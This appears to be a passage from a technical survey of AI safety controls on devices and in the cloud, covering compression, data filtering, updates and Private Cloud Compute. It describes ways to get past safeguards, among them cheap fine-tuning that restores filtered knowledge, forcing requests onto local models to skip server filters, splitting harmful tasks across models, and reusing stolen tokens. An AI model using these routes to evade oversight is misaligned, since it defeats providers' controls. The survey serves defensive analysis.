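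Llama-3.2-3B was tested twice, and its behaviour changed in opposite directions. The prompts differed, but Kaya's experiments suggest that the compression method matters too. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, which kept their overall size but destroyed their pattern. Across several shuffles, the average change in behaviour was close to zero. Applying half the real error produced about half the change. The effect therefore depends on exactly how each weight was rounded, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. One widely used format, Q4_K_M, had little effect on refusals in either Kaya's or Kadadekar's tests.

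Small tests of compression can easily mislead. Even an 8-bit copy, which hardly differs from the original, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of Kaya's prompts, though the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Huang and colleagues compared six small models before and after 4-bit compression and found changes of at most 10 points, but they used only ten harmful prompts, so 10 points is a single prompt. Judging by its name and its identical memory use in both tests, their "full-precision" Llama was also a 4-bit version, so its results can't show the effect of compression.

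Devices can also save memory by compressing the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that compressing the cache to 8 bits turned between 1% and 10% of refusals into compliance, depending on the model, and compressing it to 2 bits turned between 50% and 96%. A developer who has tested the compressed weights therefore has to test again with the cache settings the app will use.

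Given these results, a developer has to compare each build's refusals with the original model's on several hundred prompts, including harmless ones to catch a build that has started refusing too much. The results don't support a general rule that compression makes models unsafe.

### Deep Ignorance

Retraining easily brings back answers because the model still has the knowledge. Developers can try to keep a model from acquiring that knowledge by removing dangerous material from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

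The researchers drew up a list of terms from papers on dangerous biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A weaker version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that had matched the list but were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

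The team tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Some questions were too easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on this version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

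The researchers then tried to teach the missing material to the finished models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a dangerous topic. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

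Filtering a model's training data doesn't help when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions, each with a research abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when given the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract. An assistant that can search the web could look up the missing facts. The researchers point out that a person could read the same pages, so the model may add little.

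### How well the result has held up

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable training text could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing. Getting that text may be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

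Maiwald and colleagues also filtered virus proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at others. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller ones. Databases of virus proteins already exist, so finding the training data to do this is not much of an obstacle for these models.

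The resistance may also depend on how the attacker trains the model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in short training runs that the *Deep Ignorance* models could lose their advantage when the attack was set up differently.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of an article that contained a medical sentence. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both methods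 worked better as models grew. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which counters the concern that a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. Once every 50 training steps, they updated the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text the finished model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

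| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

In a model with a billion parameters, suppression meant that relearning took about 20 times as much training. But the 2.09 million tokens required are only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, which an attacker can process in very little time. These figures can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that study measured how well the model answered questions, not how well it predicted text.

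According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and poorly on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. An attempt to use it on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can separate attacking computers from defending them, since both draw on the same knowledge. Filtering is also unlikely to stop a model from writing convincing scam emails, because that takes no specialised knowledge.

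Filtering training data has one clear advantage on a device, because the model still lacks the filtered knowledge after someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. An owner can delete a local filter or turn off a mediator in minutes, but to add the missing knowledge, the owner has to find suitable text and retrain the model, or supply the facts in each prompt. This extra work will stop casual misuse, but probably not a well-prepared group.

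### Choosing a less capable model

A company can also reduce the risk by shipping a model that isn't capable enough to cause much harm. For example, a phone feature that only suggests short replies can use a model that is unable to plan a cyberattack, and that model might need fewer outside controls.

Current small models are less limited than this argument assumes. Huang and colleagues tested several, including Google's Gemma 4 E2B and IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores about 25% on it. These are the results after 4-bit compression.

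| Model | Memory used | MMLU score | Harmful prompts refused, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 GB | 57.5% | 10 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 2.0 GB | 63.9% | 10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.1 GB | 67.1% | 3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6.3 GB | 43.8% | 9 |

Granite fits in 2 gigabytes and answers almost two-thirds of the questions correctly, so it is a small general-purpose model. The most knowledgeable model in the table refused the fewest harmful prompts, 3 out of 10. With only ten prompts per model, the difference between 9 and 10 refusals isn't meaningful, but a result as low as 3 suggests that a small model won't necessarily refuse harmful prompts.

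Small models are capable enough for some attacks. Gemini Nano found most of the files containing passwords in Fleshman and Lucas's tests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the attacker's action in most of the attacks that Aljumaily and colleagues ran. The case for fewer controls on small models is therefore weak for fraud, password theft and prompt injection. It is stronger for harms that require expert knowledge, such as weapons development, because a phone-sized model probably adds little to what a web search provides.

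Specialising a model doesn't necessarily make it better at refusing harmful requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* tested two models adapted to medicine. At full precision, Meditron-7B refused only about 10% of harmful medical requests and BioMistral-7B about 31%, while the best general model refused 75%. The medical models had not been given general instruction training, which usually includes refusals.

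Restricting the output is a more dependable way to make a model narrow. An app that sorts email into 20 folders can accept a folder number from the model and discard anything else. A malicious email can still cause the model to pick the wrong folder, but it can't make the app send a message or display a fake warning. The app doesn't need a filter for harmful text because it never shows the model's text. The phone's owner could still extract a general model from the app and chat with it. To prevent that, a developer can train a small classifier that only produces folder numbers, which would also take up much less space on the phone.

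## Updates and revocation after a flaw is found

Sooner or later someone finds a prompt that gets past a filter, or a bug in the software that runs the model. The maker then has to replace the faulty part on every machine that uses it. Those machines are the provider's own servers if the model is hosted in the cloud, but they may be millions of other people's phones, laptops and appliances if it runs on devices.

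### The same repair in the cloud and on devices

Suppose someone finds a new way to word requests for help with fraud that gets past a cloud provider's filter. The provider improves the filter, tests it and installs it on its servers. Every later request then goes through the new filter, including requests from customers who never heard of the problem. While the provider works on the repair, it can block the affected feature or withdraw the model for all customers at once.

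For models on devices, the maker has to test the new filter on each supported chip and operating system, sign it, and put it on a download server. Each device then has to be switched on and connected, with enough free storage. It downloads the file, checks the signature and installs it, sometimes after a restart. The device also has to reject the old version after the update, or an attacker could reinstall it.

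Publishing the update can help attackers, who can compare the old and new files to find out what changed, then attack devices that have not installed the update. A cloud provider's filter never leaves its servers, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

### How long devices stay exposed

If a share u of the remaining unpatched devices installs the update each day, the share still exposed after t days is

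(1 − u)ᵗ

If 10% of the devices that still have the flaw install the fix each day, then out of a million devices, about 478,000 (0.9⁷, or 48%) would still have the flaw after a week and 42,000 (0.9³⁰, or 4%) after 30 days. The average device would wait ten days for the fix, and if a cloud provider took an hour to install it, its customers would be exposed for 1/240 of that time.

| Days since release | 10% update each day | 20% update each day | 10% update each day, but 5% of all devices never do |
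|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 21% | 50% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 90 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 5% |

Faster updates greatly reduce exposure in the first month. After three months, almost all the remaining exposure comes from devices that never update, such as phones that their manufacturer no longer supports. These rates are illustrative, and real ones change over time. The calculation starts on the day of release, so it excludes the time the maker needs to write the fix. If that takes three weeks, every device is exposed throughout, whereas a cloud provider can block the feature in the meantime.

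### How models and safety files reach devices

Chromium's *Component Updater* describes how Chrome can replace some of its parts without a new version of the browser. Each part arrives as a signed archive, and Chrome starts checking for updates six minutes after it opens. The rest of the browser has to work even if a part is missing.

Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome updates Gemini Nano. Chrome checks for a new model when it starts, and daily for the small sets of add-on weights that adapt the model to particular tasks. It keeps using the current model while it downloads the new one, then switches without interrupting service. Every update is a complete download, because the weights can differ so much between versions that calculating and applying the differences would be slow.

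The size of the file affects how quickly a fix can spread. At 20 megabits per second, a 4-gigabyte model takes about 27 minutes to download, while a 60-megabyte guard model takes 24 seconds. A maker that ships the guard model as a separate file can therefore update it much faster than it can update the main model.

Chrome's settings for its on-device models can change a safeguard too. In the file format that Chromium (2024) defines for these settings, a switch for each feature determines whether it may run when no text-safety check is configured. The file can also contain test prompts, each paired with text that the answer should include, which Chrome uses to check a newly downloaded model. These tests can catch a damaged model file, but a few prompts probably won't reveal that a model has become slightly more likely to help with fraud.

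When an employer removes the model through a Chrome policy, the browser deletes the file even if a page is using it, and doesn't download it again until a page or extension requests it. This is about the closest a system model service can get to a recall, but it only works on computers that still receive the employer's policies.

According to Google, when AICore updates a model on Android, the phone keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days so that it can switch back immediately if the new one fails.

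Apple ships many of its models as sealed disk images. It normally updates these images with the operating system but can also deliver them separately. At start-up, macOS checks that each image matches its seal before making the contents available. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) counted 28 of these images in macOS 26.2 on a Mac with AI features turned on. One contains trusted certificates and the other 27 are for AI, including a safety guardrail for code generation.

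An Apple user who postpones a system update may also postpone a new model. Apple told developers in February 2026 that the model changes when a person installs iOS 26.4, and announced guardrails that block harmless content less often. Until everyone has updated, the old and new models are both in use, and Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to make their apps work with every version. According to *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an app can neither choose a model version nor find out which one it is using. An app therefore can't keep an outdated model in use, but it also can't turn off a feature only on devices with a flawed model.

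A publisher cannot remotely update or delete a model file that a user has downloaded. The publisher can remove the file from its website and release a better one, but the old copy keeps working and can be copied again.

### Preventing a return to the old version

An old update's signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the update, so an attacker who can replace files on a device can reinstall the old version unless the device also checks the version number. The maker puts this number inside the signed package, and the device stores the lowest number it may accept. If version 12 of a filter is flawed and version 13 fixes it, the device raises its minimum to 13 and rejects version 12.

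If the device keeps this minimum in an ordinary file, an attacker can restore an older copy of the file along with the old filter. A security chip's counter prevents this, as it does for quotas, but in both cases an owner who can patch out the check can bypass it.

Rollback prevention conflicts with fallbacks like the one AICore keeps for three days. If a phone raises its minimum accepted version before it has tested the new one, a faulty update can leave it with no working model. If it waits, the flawed version remains available. The maker can avoid both problems by releasing the old, reliable model with the repaired filter as version 14. A phone that has trouble with version 13 can then install version 14 without accepting a lower version number.

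### Ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp

llama.cpp is an open-source library, written in C and C++, that loads a model file and runs it on an ordinary processor or graphics chip. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, call it the most widely integrated engine for local models, used by Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. The two researchers, from the security company Cyera, presented ten vulnerabilities in it at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026.

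The flaws are errors in how the program manages memory. In C and C++, programmers have to reserve and release memory themselves. In a use-after-free error, one part of a program releases a block of memory while another part is still using it. By then the block may contain different data, possibly supplied by an attacker. Others among the ten involve miscalculated sizes, which can make the program read or write outside the block it reserved. Such errors can crash a program, disclose its memory, or let an attacker run code. Content filters and refusal training can't prevent this, because the fault is in the software that runs the model.

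The two most severe flaws score 9.2 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS and 8.1 on an older one. They affect the web server that comes with llama.cpp, but only if its operator has turned on an option that unloads an idle model to save memory. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), the official record of one of them, states that attackers can run code on the server without logging in. Tokarev and Itach, who demonstrated part of such an attack, are more cautious and write that a complete takeover would need further steps. On Android, however, they ran code with the permissions of an app that used the vulnerable library. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the server flaw by 7 August.

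The project was slow to fix the flaws. Tokarev and Itach started reporting them in July 2025, and the project closed several of their reports without a fix. In December, the developers replaced the Android code, which only partly solved the problem there. Four days later, they added the server option that contained the two most severe flaws. When the researchers checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both server flaws. The researchers then published their own patches for all five, which were the only remedy listed in VulnCheck's record in August.

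The developers of a free project have to decide which reports to spend time on. llama.cpp's security policy asks researchers to wait at least 90 days before publishing a flaw, and it rejects reports written entirely by AI. In January, ngxson, one of the developers, narrowed the definition of a vulnerability (*security*, 2026). That may reduce the number of weak reports, but it doesn't protect users from a real flaw outside that definition.

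Operators could protect themselves without a patch by turning off the option that unloads an idle model and putting a gateway that requires a login in front of the server. Each operator had to hear about the problem and make these changes, since nobody could make them for all operators at once.

The llama.cpp project handled a later flaw faster. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the developers released a fix on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 and affected an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines.

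### Why programs with their own copy lag behind

Many programs include their own copy of llama.cpp instead of using one shared copy on the computer. After the project publishes a fix, each program's developer has to add it, test the program, and release a new version, which the user then has to install. A delay at any step leaves the user exposed. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, therefore advises companies to look for every application that includes llama.cpp indirectly.

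Linux distributions add another step, because they package their own versions. On 7 August, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) listed one of the server flaws in the current long-term release as "Needs evaluation". On 17 October, OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-43631* (2026) still listed no fixed version. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* lists the status of Debian's own package as "undetermined". Administrators therefore can't tell from these records whether the packages are vulnerable.

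The official record of the flaw lists affected versions only up to build 9060, but Tokarev and Itach still found the flaw in build 9445. An administrator who relied on the list could have judged the later build safe.

An old copy occasionally predates a flaw. The flaw disclosed in November affects builds 11450 to 12657, and both Ubuntu packages that OSV lists are older than build 11450. Programs that use llama.cpp's library without its web server also don't have the two server flaws.

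Users may also have to wait for a fix after developers have written it. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) describes two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that an attacker could combine to run code and keep access to the computer. Ollama's developers added a fix to the source code on 11 May 2026 but had not included it in a release when Hartmann wrote. The flaws were especially awkward because the updater would normally deliver the fix.

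### Devices without a connection

A device without a network connection misses new rules and revocations, so it needs limits that take effect automatically. One option is to give each model, filter and set of rules a signed expiry date. A technician can bring new versions on a storage drive, and the device checks their signatures and version numbers as it would for a download. Leases based on attestation work similarly but require fresh evidence from the machine.

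A shorter expiry period limits how long a flawed model stays in use, but makes the model more likely to stop working before the next update. Suppose a technician visits a hospital every 30 days to update a model that expires after 45. If someone discovers a flaw the day after a visit, the hospital uses the flawed model for another 29 days, or at most 44 if the technician doesn't come. A seven-day limit would reduce this to six days, but the model would then be unavailable for 23 days out of every 30. An attacker could also cause an outage by blocking updates until the model expires.

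A safe reduced mode makes expiry less disruptive. Microsoft lists fail-safe behaviour among the safeguards for actions with serious or irreversible consequences. When the hospital's model expires, the software could stop it from changing patient records or recommending doses but still let staff use it to search the hospital's guidelines and see the original text. In a factory, the software could block the model from changing machine settings while the ordinary control system keeps production going at the last approved values. Both sites need a way to work without the model anyway, because hardware can fail too.

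The right response also depends on the flaw. A bug that only a remote caller can exploit matters less on a machine without a network connection, and stopping the model there could do more harm than the bug. A model that sometimes gives the wrong dose is dangerous with or without a connection. The maker usually can't predict which kind of flaw will appear, so it could set a short expiry period for risky functions and a longer one for the rest. The hospital may also need an emergency override that lasts a few hours and records who used it and why.

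### When the central change is the mistake

The speed of cloud updates is a disadvantage when an update is faulty. Suppose a provider's new filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, while the old one blocked 0.05%. Every customer would have the problem at once, and a hospital that depends on the service couldn't keep using the old filter while the provider investigates.

Providers can limit the damage by sending a small part of the traffic through the new filter first. If that part contains 10,000 harmless prompts, the faulty filter would block about 100 instead of the expected 5, which is enough to reveal the error before the rest of the traffic reaches it. Testing in stages delays an urgent repair, though, so the provider must weigh the danger of a hasty fix against that of leaving the flaw in place longer.

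A cloud provider can reverse a bad change as quickly as it made it. A faulty update to on-device software takes longer to remove because each device has to install the correction. Like cloud providers, makers of on-device software can release updates in stages, and devices that haven't yet installed the faulty version can go straight to the corrected one.

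## Cloud inference that the operator cannot read

Cloud hosting lets a provider fix a filter for every customer at once, but it usually also lets the provider's staff read and store prompts. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to prevent staff from doing so. The service handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why a promise not to keep logs is weak. Outsiders usually can't check it, a new software version can start logging prompts by accident, and an administrator fixing an outage can copy private data. End-to-end encryption, which Apple uses for its messaging service, would keep the operator out, but the server needs the unencrypted prompt to run the model. Apple therefore lets the server decrypt each prompt, but builds the server so that nobody can log in to it and it deletes the prompt after replying.

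### From the device to the server

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe how a request travels through the system.

1. The device proves that it is eligible. It contacts Apple's Identity Service, which checks that it may use the system.
2. The device receives a long-lived token. The Identity Service signs this token without seeing it, so Apple can't later match the token to the device.
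3. The device exchanges the long-lived token for single-use tokens. It contacts the Token Granting Service through a relay run by another company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, found that a Mac keeps about 50 single-use tokens in stock.
4. The device verifies the servers. Apple's load balancer suggests a few, and the device accepts only those whose attestation matches software in a public log.
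5. The device sends the request through the relay. It encrypts the prompt and the long-lived token so that only the chosen servers can read them, and attaches a single-use token outside the encryption.
6. Apple's gateway checks the single-use token and passes the request to a server. The server decrypts the prompt, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the reply.

No single party needs to see both the user's identity and the prompt.

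| Party | Knows the device's network address | Knows who the user is | Can read the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relay | Yes | No | No |
| Token Granting Service | No | No | No |
| Gateway | No | No | No |
| Server that runs the model | No | Only if the prompt reveals it | Yes, until it has replied |

This separation fails if Apple and the relay's operator share their records. It also can't hide a name that the user types into the prompt.

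A device can limit the damage from a compromised server by encrypting each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. If the load balancer chooses k of n servers without knowing who the user is, one compromised server can decrypt about k/n of all requests, or 0.1% when k is 10 and n is 10,000. The attacker also can't steer a particular person's requests to that server.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. The only log entries and measurements that can leave a server are of types that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. Each server also creates a new random key for its data disk whenever it restarts, so anything left on the disk from before becomes unreadable.

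### How a blind signature works

With ordinary signatures, the Identity Service could record each token with the customer's name and recognise it later. A blind signature prevents this. The device disguises the token, the service signs the disguised version, and the device then removes the disguise. The signature stays valid.

Apple's version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. The signer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The signature on a message m is mᵈ mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power e, mod N, and confirming that the result is m.

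To get a blind signature, the device picks a random blinding factor r and sends the signer

m′ = m · rᵉ mod N

The signer returns

s′ = (m′)ᵈ mod N

Raising rᵉ to the power d gives r, so s′ equals mᵈ · r mod N. The device removes r by multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by r mod N:

s = s′ · r⁻¹ mod N = mᵈ mod N

Take N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, with the message 7 and the blinding factor 3.

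1. The device computes 7 × 3³ = 189, which leaves 24 after division by 55, and sends 24.
2. The signer computes 24²⁷ mod 55 = 29 and returns 29.
3. The inverse of 3 is 37, because 3 × 37 = 111 leaves 1. The device computes 29 × 37 = 1,073, which leaves 28. The final signature is 28.
4. Anyone can check it, since 28³ = 21,952 leaves 7.

The signer saw only 24 and 29, while the service that later checks the token sees 7 and 28. The signer can't work out the message from 24, because a device with the message 2 and the blinding factor 23 would also have sent 24.

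Anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11 and calculate d, but real keys use a well-chosen N hundreds of digits long, which nobody can feasibly factor. Real systems also hash and pad the message before signing, because otherwise an attacker could multiply two signatures to forge a third. Blinding doesn't hide when tokens are collected or used. If only one device collects tokens in a given minute and someone uses one a second later, an observer can guess that it was the same device.

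### Which controls survive

| Control | Ordinary cloud service | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Account or API key | Eligibility check, then anonymous tokens |
| Quotas | The gateway counts each account's use | The Token Granting Service limits how many single-use tokens it issues |
| Filters | Run on the server, and staff can review what they block | Can run on the server, but staff can't review the text |
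| Logs | Can include prompts and replies | Only predefined technical records |
| Linking one user's requests | Possible through the account, address or card | The design aims to prevent it |
| Suspension | The provider closes an account | The Token Granting Service refuses a long-lived token |
| Updates | The provider changes its servers | The same, but Apple must list the software in a public log first |

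The weights also stay on the servers, as in any cloud service.

Automatic filters are affected least, because a classifier can score and block a prompt without storing it. Dittmar and colleagues write that Apple's filters resemble those of other AI services. But Apple can't read the blocked prompts to see which were harmless. A predefined counter could show that a new filter blocks twice as much as the old one, but Apple would then have to look for the cause using its own test prompts or examples that users choose to report.

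Suspension becomes much less precise. The Token Granting Service can count how often a long-lived token has been used to request single-use tokens, but it has no record of what the user did with them. It can therefore suspend a user who sends too many requests, but not one who sends a few dangerous ones.

Apple left itself a way to change this by including the long-lived token in the encrypted request. For example, a server could report a token after its user had sent ten prompts that a filter blocked, and the Token Granting Service could then refuse that token, without any employee reading the prompts. Apple says it doesn't currently use the token to act against abuse. To do so, the system would have to keep a count for each token across requests, which would weaken the guarantee that nobody can link those requests.

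Apple can deploy a fix as soon as it lists the new software's measurement in the log. It then has up to 90 days to publish the software, so a new version can process prompts for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

### The study presented at WiSec 2026

Dittmar and colleagues analysed Apple's software on a Mac and a research iPhone, altered the tokens stored on their devices, and built a chat program that sent their own prompts to the service. According to the slides they presented at WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, they sent over 40,000 requests using more than 60 long-lived tokens. They confirmed that Apple's devices follow the published protocol but found several weaknesses in how the system handles tokens.

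| Finding | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| The service accepted the same "one-time" token two to five times | A user could get more requests than the quota allows |
| The service didn't check that the two tokens in a request belonged together | Tokens moved from another Mac still worked |
| The servers didn't check the signature on the long-lived token | An attacker could evade a future system that blocks abusive tokens |
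| An extra value connects a single-use token to its long-lived token | Someone with that value and both tokens could link a user's requests |
| One device could obtain six long-lived tokens in a row | A user could multiply the daily quota |

None of these gives a stranger free access, because each request still needs a valid single-use token. The link between tokens matters most for privacy. Apple reduces this risk by letting only the server that processes the request receive all the parts needed to make the link. That server could still link requests if it kept the tokens, so unlinkability depends on the server deleting its data as well as on blind signatures.

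The quotas worked, though imprecisely. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, so six could in principle allow 6,000. A separate check sometimes disabled a token for one to two months, in one case after only 400 consecutive requests in a day. The researchers suspect that Apple periodically scans for heavily used tokens.

The study provides only limited evidence that Apple keeps no prompts. The model's replies didn't depend on earlier requests, but a server could store prompts without using them in later replies. The researchers worked from the user's side and didn't inspect Apple's live servers. Apple publishes the server programs but only part of their source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to check that the two match.

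Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and its checks unchanged.

### Stolen tokens

Zhou and colleagues studied the theft of these tokens. In their scenario, a victim installs malware and approves its request to read the tokens. The attacker can then use them on another Mac, and Apple counts the attacker's requests against the victim's quota. In tests on the researchers' own machines, a Mac that Apple had temporarily blocked for excessive use regained access immediately with tokens from a second Mac.

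The long-lived token stayed valid for several days, so a thief could use up more than one day's quota. The victim could not cancel the token and saw only a message that the service was unavailable. Apple could not trace the thief, because the relay hid the thief's network address.

Apple paid the researchers a reward and restricted access to the stored tokens in macOS 26.2. Zhou and colleagues consider this a partial fix because malware with greater control of the computer may still be able to read the tokens. They say Apple was working on further patches. The underlying problem is that the servers receive nothing that ties a token to the device that obtained it. A key in a security chip could tie the two together, but an ordinary device key would identify the device with every request. Apple would need a way to prove that a token is on the right device without revealing which device that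 is.

### Outside inspection and outside hardware

Apple gives researchers more help in finding flaws than most cloud providers do. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on a Mac and rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. According to SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, an outside researcher used these tools to find a flaw in the software that starts a server. Attestation covered the installed programs but not some of the settings files those programs write. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000.

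Verification became more complicated in June 2026, when Apple began running some of its models on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple still controls the software and applies the same privacy requirements. For parts that could leak prompts if compromised, Apple requires attestation evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's failure isn't enough to make a device trust a compromised server. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

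### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service for its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, it helps the Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages and gives more timely suggestions in Magic Cue, a feature of the Pixel 10.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar choice of which controls to keep and which to give up. A separate server checks the device, limits its use and issues an anonymous token. Requests pass through a relay run by another company. Administrators can't log in to the servers, which discard prompts when the user's session ends. Google can collect statistics about use, but only as totals with added noise.

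Apple's and Google's systems differ mainly in how a device decides to trust a server. An Apple device compares the server's attestation with the public log. In Google's 2025 design, Google's own systems check the attestation and give approved servers a secret key, and the phone checks that the server has this key. Users therefore rely more on Google's internal checks. Google also published hashes of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when an app has used the service.

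NCC Group audited the system between April and September 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the audit found three problems with attestation, and timing differences in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal which user had sent a request. Google rated the timing leak as low risk because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person. NCC Group (2025) states that Google had fixed some of the issues the audit raised or was working on them.

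Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for a service that had retained no user data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that this would give assistants continuity across a person's devices. A server that deletes each prompt leaves little for a later intruder to steal, but stored memories would remain a target for as long as Google kept them. Their privacy would therefore depend on who can obtain the decryption keys.

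### Choosing between the device and the cloud

Many products send easy requests to a model on the device and hard ones to the cloud. On macOS 15.4, Dittmar and colleagues found that proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, while summarising selected text and suggesting email replies used Private Cloud Compute. The operating system made the choice without telling the user and had no setting to use only local models. The researchers list automatic email previews as running locally, although they also warn that all of a user's emails go to the cloud for summaries.

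Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to other companies' apps in June 2026, so outside developers can now choose between the local and cloud models themselves. Apps don't need API keys, but each user has a daily limit. Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* restricts free access to members of its programme for small developers with fewer than two million first-time downloads. WWDC Notes' *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute* recommends the cloud model for complex reasoning and long texts, and the local one for offline use or apps that can't accept a daily limit.

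A request's route determines which controls apply to it. A request that stays on the device passes only through local filters and quotas. A request to Private Cloud Compute also has to pass an eligibility check and any server-side filter, and it counts against a server-side quota. With an ordinary cloud model, the provider can also log the request and suspend the account.

An attacker who can force a request onto the device can therefore avoid the server's controls. The simplest way is to block the network connection. Using up the victim's quota, as Zhou and colleagues did with copied tokens, could have the same effect. An app that falls back to its local model would keep working, but without the server's filter. Developers may also find it hard to tell why cloud requests are failing. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a post on Apple's developer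 forum, a developer reports hitting a limit after about 786 requests while the indicators of quota use never changed.

An attacker can threaten a user's privacy by forcing a request into the cloud. Suppose an assistant summarises short emails locally and sends long ones to an ordinary cloud model. An attacker could add 50 pages of filler to an email so that the assistant uploads the whole conversation, including the user's earlier private messages. The provider might log the conversation, and the user would pay for the extra text. With Private Cloud Compute, the messages would still leave the device and use up quota, but the server should delete them after replying.

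A developer can make both attacks less useful by applying the same text filter and the same limits on tools to either model's output, so that safety does not depend on the route. If a feature needs the server's filter, it should stop working when the server is unavailable. Fixed rules, such as never uploading medical records, should take priority over any estimate of how hard a request is. The server has to run its own filter too, because an owner or malware can alter the device's software so that it falsely reports that a local check has taken place.

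Even then, an attacker can divide a harmful task between the two models. The cloud model might write several harmless-looking parts of a program, which the attacker then combines using the local model. A filter on either model would check only part of the task. An ordinary provider could at least search its logs for a connection between the cloud requests, but Apple could not.

### The dispute over keeping records

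Privacy engineers think the main benefit of such systems is that they keep no records, so there is nothing for thieves or courts to obtain. In *Private AI*, Sun describes a similar approach from TikTok, in which even the service provider cannot access the user's data.

Recent failures support the case for technical enforcement. Kang (2026) notes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers of ordinary zero-data-retention services have no evidence that the software follows the policy. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, then removed 125 provider endpoints from its zero-retention list.

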